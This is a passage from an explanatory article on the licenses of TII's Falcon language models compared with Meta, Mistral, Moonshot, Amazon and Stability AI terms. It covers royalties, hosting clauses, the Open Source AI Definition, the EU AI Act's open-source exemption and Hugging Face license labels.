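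This complaint has some merit, because the copyright permission is irrevocable only for people who meet its conditions, and one condition is to obey a document that TII can rewrite. A company with written permission under the first license at least knew its royalty rate. Still, the complaint is about what TII could do, and a court might not let it use an acceptable use policy to extract money. wrh00 also suggested that TII might bring royalties back once people had grown comfortable with the model. None of the later model licenses on TII's page includes royalties.

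TII also replaced "open source" with "open access" in its warning to readers of the license. Someone at TII had probably noticed that the term "open source" was a problem, though the edit alone does not prove it.

The new license also contains a drafting mistake. Anyone who passes the model on must include the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 covers trademarks and the hosting rules are in section 9. The intention is clear enough, but a company's lawyers would have had to consider the error.

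### Use restrictions and restrictions on competitors

The most careful criticism of the license is *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), written by Alek Tarkowski for the European think tank Open Future. It compares the release with that of Meta's Llama 2, which it calls a prime case of "openwashing", or presenting a restricted product as open. It also calls the term "open access" confusing, since the phrase normally refers to academic publishing.

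Tarkowski accepts that both of TII's restrictions are incompatible with the Open Source Definition but argues that they should be judged separately. Restrictions on use are meant to reduce the harm that people can do with a model, and some supporters of openness consider them an acceptable trade-off for sharing it. A hosting clause instead controls who may compete in selling access to the model, and Tarkowski considers it more controversial.

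The distinction is useful because a developer can defend one kind of restriction without defending the other. It is less clear in TII's case, because TII can rewrite the use policy at will and so could in principle use it against competitors.

Open Future expected the hosting clause to limit businesses but probably not researchers and amateurs, who could run the model themselves. That seems too optimistic for a model this large. A user in wrh00's discussion said it needed 320 gigabytes of memory even after compression, or four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte data-center chips. Most people without such hardware would have had to rent access from a host, and each host needed a license from TII.

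Open Future also pointed out that TII had trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud and Amazon offered the model to its own customers. It suggested that the clause protected this relationship. That is possible, but the terms between TII and Amazon were not public, and Amazon may simply have obtained the separate license that TII asked every host to get.

Even people close to TII described the license differently. In the abstract of their paper on the Falcon series, Almazrouei and colleagues wrote that TII was releasing all three main models under "a permissive license", but a table in the same paper lists a "responsible use license" for Falcon 180B. In November 2023 the Department of Government Enablement - Abu Dhabi (2023) announced that it would use Falcon models in the emirate's public services platform, and described Falcon 180B as "based on the Apache 2.0 license" and "open-source and royalty-free".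 The license was based on the Apache text and most users paid nothing, but this description would lead readers to think, wrongly, that Falcon 180B came on the same terms as Falcon 40B.

### TII's licenses after Falcon 180B

TII dropped the hosting clause with the release of Falcon 2 11B in May 2024. Anyone could now offer the model as a service, and could put their own license terms on modified versions as long as they passed on the use policy. The license for Falcon Mamba 7B, released in August 2024, has the same conditions. In December 2024, TII replaced these single-model licenses with the TII Falcon License, which it can attach to any model. This license is also royalty-free and has no hosting clause, but it keeps the credit line and the use policy that TII can change.

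Falcon-H1, from May 2025, also has a custom license. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on how much their developers disclose, lists its license as the "Falcon LLM License, not an open license". That name most likely refers to the general license of December 2024.

In Open Future's terms, TII dropped its restriction on competitors within eight months but kept its restrictions on use. TII did not explain the change, but the model's size may be part of the reason, since many companies can run an 11-billion-parameter model themselves and a hosting fee would have brought in little.

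TII's terms for the Falcon mobile app, in force since November 2025, give TII all rights to the app's outputs and forbid using the app to train competing services. The first Falcon license also made a claim about outputs, but the app's claim is easier to enforce because users have to accept the terms.

### Thresholds at other developers

Many developers now require large companies to pay or negotiate, while letting everyone else use a model for free. These licenses differ in how they define a large company and who must meet their terms.

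| Model or license | Trigger | Consequence | Developer's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Falcon license, 2023 | Commercial use; attributable revenue above $1 million | Permission; 10% royalty on the excess | Open source |
| Llama 2 (Meta), 2023 | More than 700 million monthly users | License from Meta | Open source |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Hosting the model for others | Separate license from TII | Open access |
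| Stability AI Community License, 2024 | Yearly revenue above $1 million | Enterprise license for commercial use | Open release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 2026 | Hosting, with yearly revenue above $20 million | Separate agreement | Open-weight, for the newer K3.1 Pro |
| Mistral Large 4, 2026 | Running a model-hosting business | License from Mistral for commercial use | Open weight |
| Ergo (Amazon), 2026 | Hosting, with yearly revenue above $20 million | Separate contract | Open weights |

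The company in the earlier example earns $10 million a year from an accounting program and uses a model for one feature. Under the first Falcon license, it needed permission and owed between nothing and $900,000. Stability AI, which makes image generators, requires it to have an enterprise license because the terms count the company's whole revenue. Meta's limit would never affect it, since only a handful of companies have 700 million users. The three 2026 licenses in the table do not affect it either, because it does not sell access to the model.

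By contrast, Meta's user limit would probably not affect a cloud company with $50 million in revenue, but that company needs an agreement for each of the three 2026 models. The restrictions now fall on companies that rent out models instead of companies that build products.

Basing the thresholds on total revenue solves the worst practical problem of the Falcon royalty, because every company knows its total revenue and nobody has to estimate how much one feature brings in. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, an article on the German site KIberblick, Amazon also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group that sells only a little model hosting quickly passes the limit.

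The new difficulty is deciding what counts as hosting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that the French developer Mistral exempts products that build the model into particular features, but not services that give customers "meaningful control over the inputs". A chatbot that lets customers ask anything could be classed either way, and he advises companies building one to ask Mistral first. Any company with a hosting business also needs Mistral's license for all commercial use of the model, although internal use is free.

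Mistral has no revenue threshold, which may make its terms only slightly stricter in practice than Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3, which set a $20 million threshold. The newsletter Interconnected called Moonshot's figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had started with a milder condition. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under the MIT license, another standard open-source license, with an added clause requiring companies to display the name "Kimi K2" in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. "Badgeware" is software whose license makes users show the developer's name or logo.

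Moming Duan responded with questions that would have been equally relevant to the first Falcon license. Does the condition apply if a developer only uses Kimi to clean a dataset and then trains another model on it? What is a derivative work of a model? Who counts the users when others may sublicense it? In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) warned that modified open-source licenses were creating "a quagmire of legal noncompliance".

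The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) was blunter, calling the K2 terms a "janky modified version of the MIT license" in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. He also noted that Moonshot no longer described Kimi K3's license as a modified MIT one. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has another license label, "kimi-k3.1-pro", on its Moonshot AI model card.

The developers of the leading 2026 models now describe them more carefully. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes an "open-weight model", Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as "a fully open-weights model", and Mistral's announcement is titled *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. All three descriptions accurately indicate that a company can download the model, but the license determines what the company may do with it.

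None of this shows that the Falcon episode influenced anyone. Meta published the Llama 2 license seven weeks after TII's switch, but it had its own reasons to keep its largest rivals from using its model. Hosting clauses also have an older source in the licenses aimed at cloud providers that database companies such as MongoDB and Elastic adopted years before Falcon existed. The table shows that TII was early in charging by revenue for a model it called open, but other companies may have adopted similar terms only because they faced the same problem of giving away something expensive.

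### Mistral's move to Apache 2.0 and back

Mistral, like TII, moved a strong model to a standard license. Its documentation page *Model weights* begins with "We open-source both pre-trained models and instruction-tuned models", but lists an earlier Mistral Large under a research license, with a commercial license for sale to companies. In December 2025, *Introducing Mistral 3* (Mistral AI, 2025) announced that Mistral Large 3 and the rest of that family were under Apache 2.0, so companies no longer needed Mistral's permission to use its largest model.

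Like TII, Mistral used more restrictive licenses after releasing a flagship model under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants the right to use a model "without restriction" and then withdraws all rights from companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The limit also covers their employees, so an engineer at a large bank could not rely on the license even for a hobby project. The text also refers to a "restriction in (b)", although it has no clause (b). Ten months after Mistral Large 3, Mistral previewed its next flagship model, Large 4, and later released the weights under the custom license with the hosting rule.

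### The Open Source AI Definition

Because the Open Source Definition fits trained models poorly, the Open Source Initiative published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires developers to provide what others need to modify the system:

- the weights, under open terms;
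- the complete code used to train and run the system, under an open-source license;
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Developers must describe the data in full, including how they collected and filtered it, and say where to get the available parts. They do not have to publish all of it. Critics of this compromise objected that nobody can really study a model without its data. Supporters answered that privacy and copyright law often prevent publication.

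The first Falcon license does not qualify as open source because businesses had to ask permission. Falcon 180B does not qualify either, because of its hosting clause and use policy. The weights of Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0 do qualify, so whether the whole model does depends on its data and code.

TII did better than most on data. It published a detailed account of how it filtered its web dataset, along with an extract of about 600 billion tokens, or 12% of the full dataset's roughly 5 trillion. Falcon 40B trained on about 750 billion tokens of English web pages, so the extract could cover at most 80% of those and at most 60% of all its training data. The definition does not require the release of the rest of the data, but it does require a full description of the remaining sources, such as books and online conversations, which TII described in less detail.

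The code is a bigger obstacle. TII trained Falcon 40B with in-house software called Gigatron, which has no known public release. On a strict reading, the model therefore fails the definition even under Apache 2.0. When volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, however, the Open Source Initiative listed Falcon among those that would probably pass if their legal terms changed. It did not say which Falcon model it meant, and the missing code makes that verdict hard to accept for Falcon 40B.

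A developer can release a model under an Apache license while disclosing much less about it than TII did about Falcon 40B. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry reports no information on the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning. Businesses can use Mistral Large 3 as freely as Falcon 40B, but it is further from meeting the definition.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the meaning of "open source" a legal question. Developers of general-purpose models have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. Developers outside the EU, such as TII, that meet these conditions also don't have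 to appoint a representative there.

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it reads the exemption. They are not binding on courts, but they make it fairly easy to work out how each kind of license would fare:

- A royalty fails. Users must be able to use, modify and distribute the model without paying, and having to buy a separate commercial license for particular uses is also a reason for exclusion.
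- A user threshold like Meta's fails. The Commission names restrictions triggered by the number of users as an example of terms that are not open source.
- Apache 2.0 passes, so Falcon 40B would probably qualify, since TII published its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The missing training code does not matter here.

Hosting clauses most likely fail for the same reason as the royalty, because they require a separate license for one kind of commercial use. It is less clear whether use policies fail. The Commission tolerates narrow, proportionate restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights, and some of TII's later terms might qualify. A policy that TII can change at any time would be harder to defend.

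Qualifying for the exemption makes a limited difference. Even an exempt developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Falcon 40B's 2,800 petaflop-days come to about 2.4 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 180B's 43,500 to about 3.8 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold. A model above the threshold would not gain the exemption by switching to Apache 2.0.

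The Act did not apply when TII launched Falcon 40B, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If TII launched the model in Europe today, the royalty would disqualify it from an exemption that it would probably receive under Apache 2.0.

### License labels on Hugging Face

Most users look at the license label on the model card rather than compare the license with a legal definition, and labels are often unreliable once several developers have reused a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 364,000 datasets on Hugging Face and followed them into 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers replaced restrictive license terms with a permissive license.

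That figure measures what people do with other people's models, not how often developers mislabel their own. The outdated royalty warning on Samantha's card was the opposite problem. But the study suggests that Falcon's confused labels were unusual mainly for how well the edit history documents them.

Even a correct label is less useful when the license is custom. A company can search Hugging Face for "apache-2.0" and know roughly what it may do with every result. A company that sees Amazon's label for Ergo, "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license", learns only that there is another license to read. The same was true of "tii-falcon-llm" for a day in May 2023.
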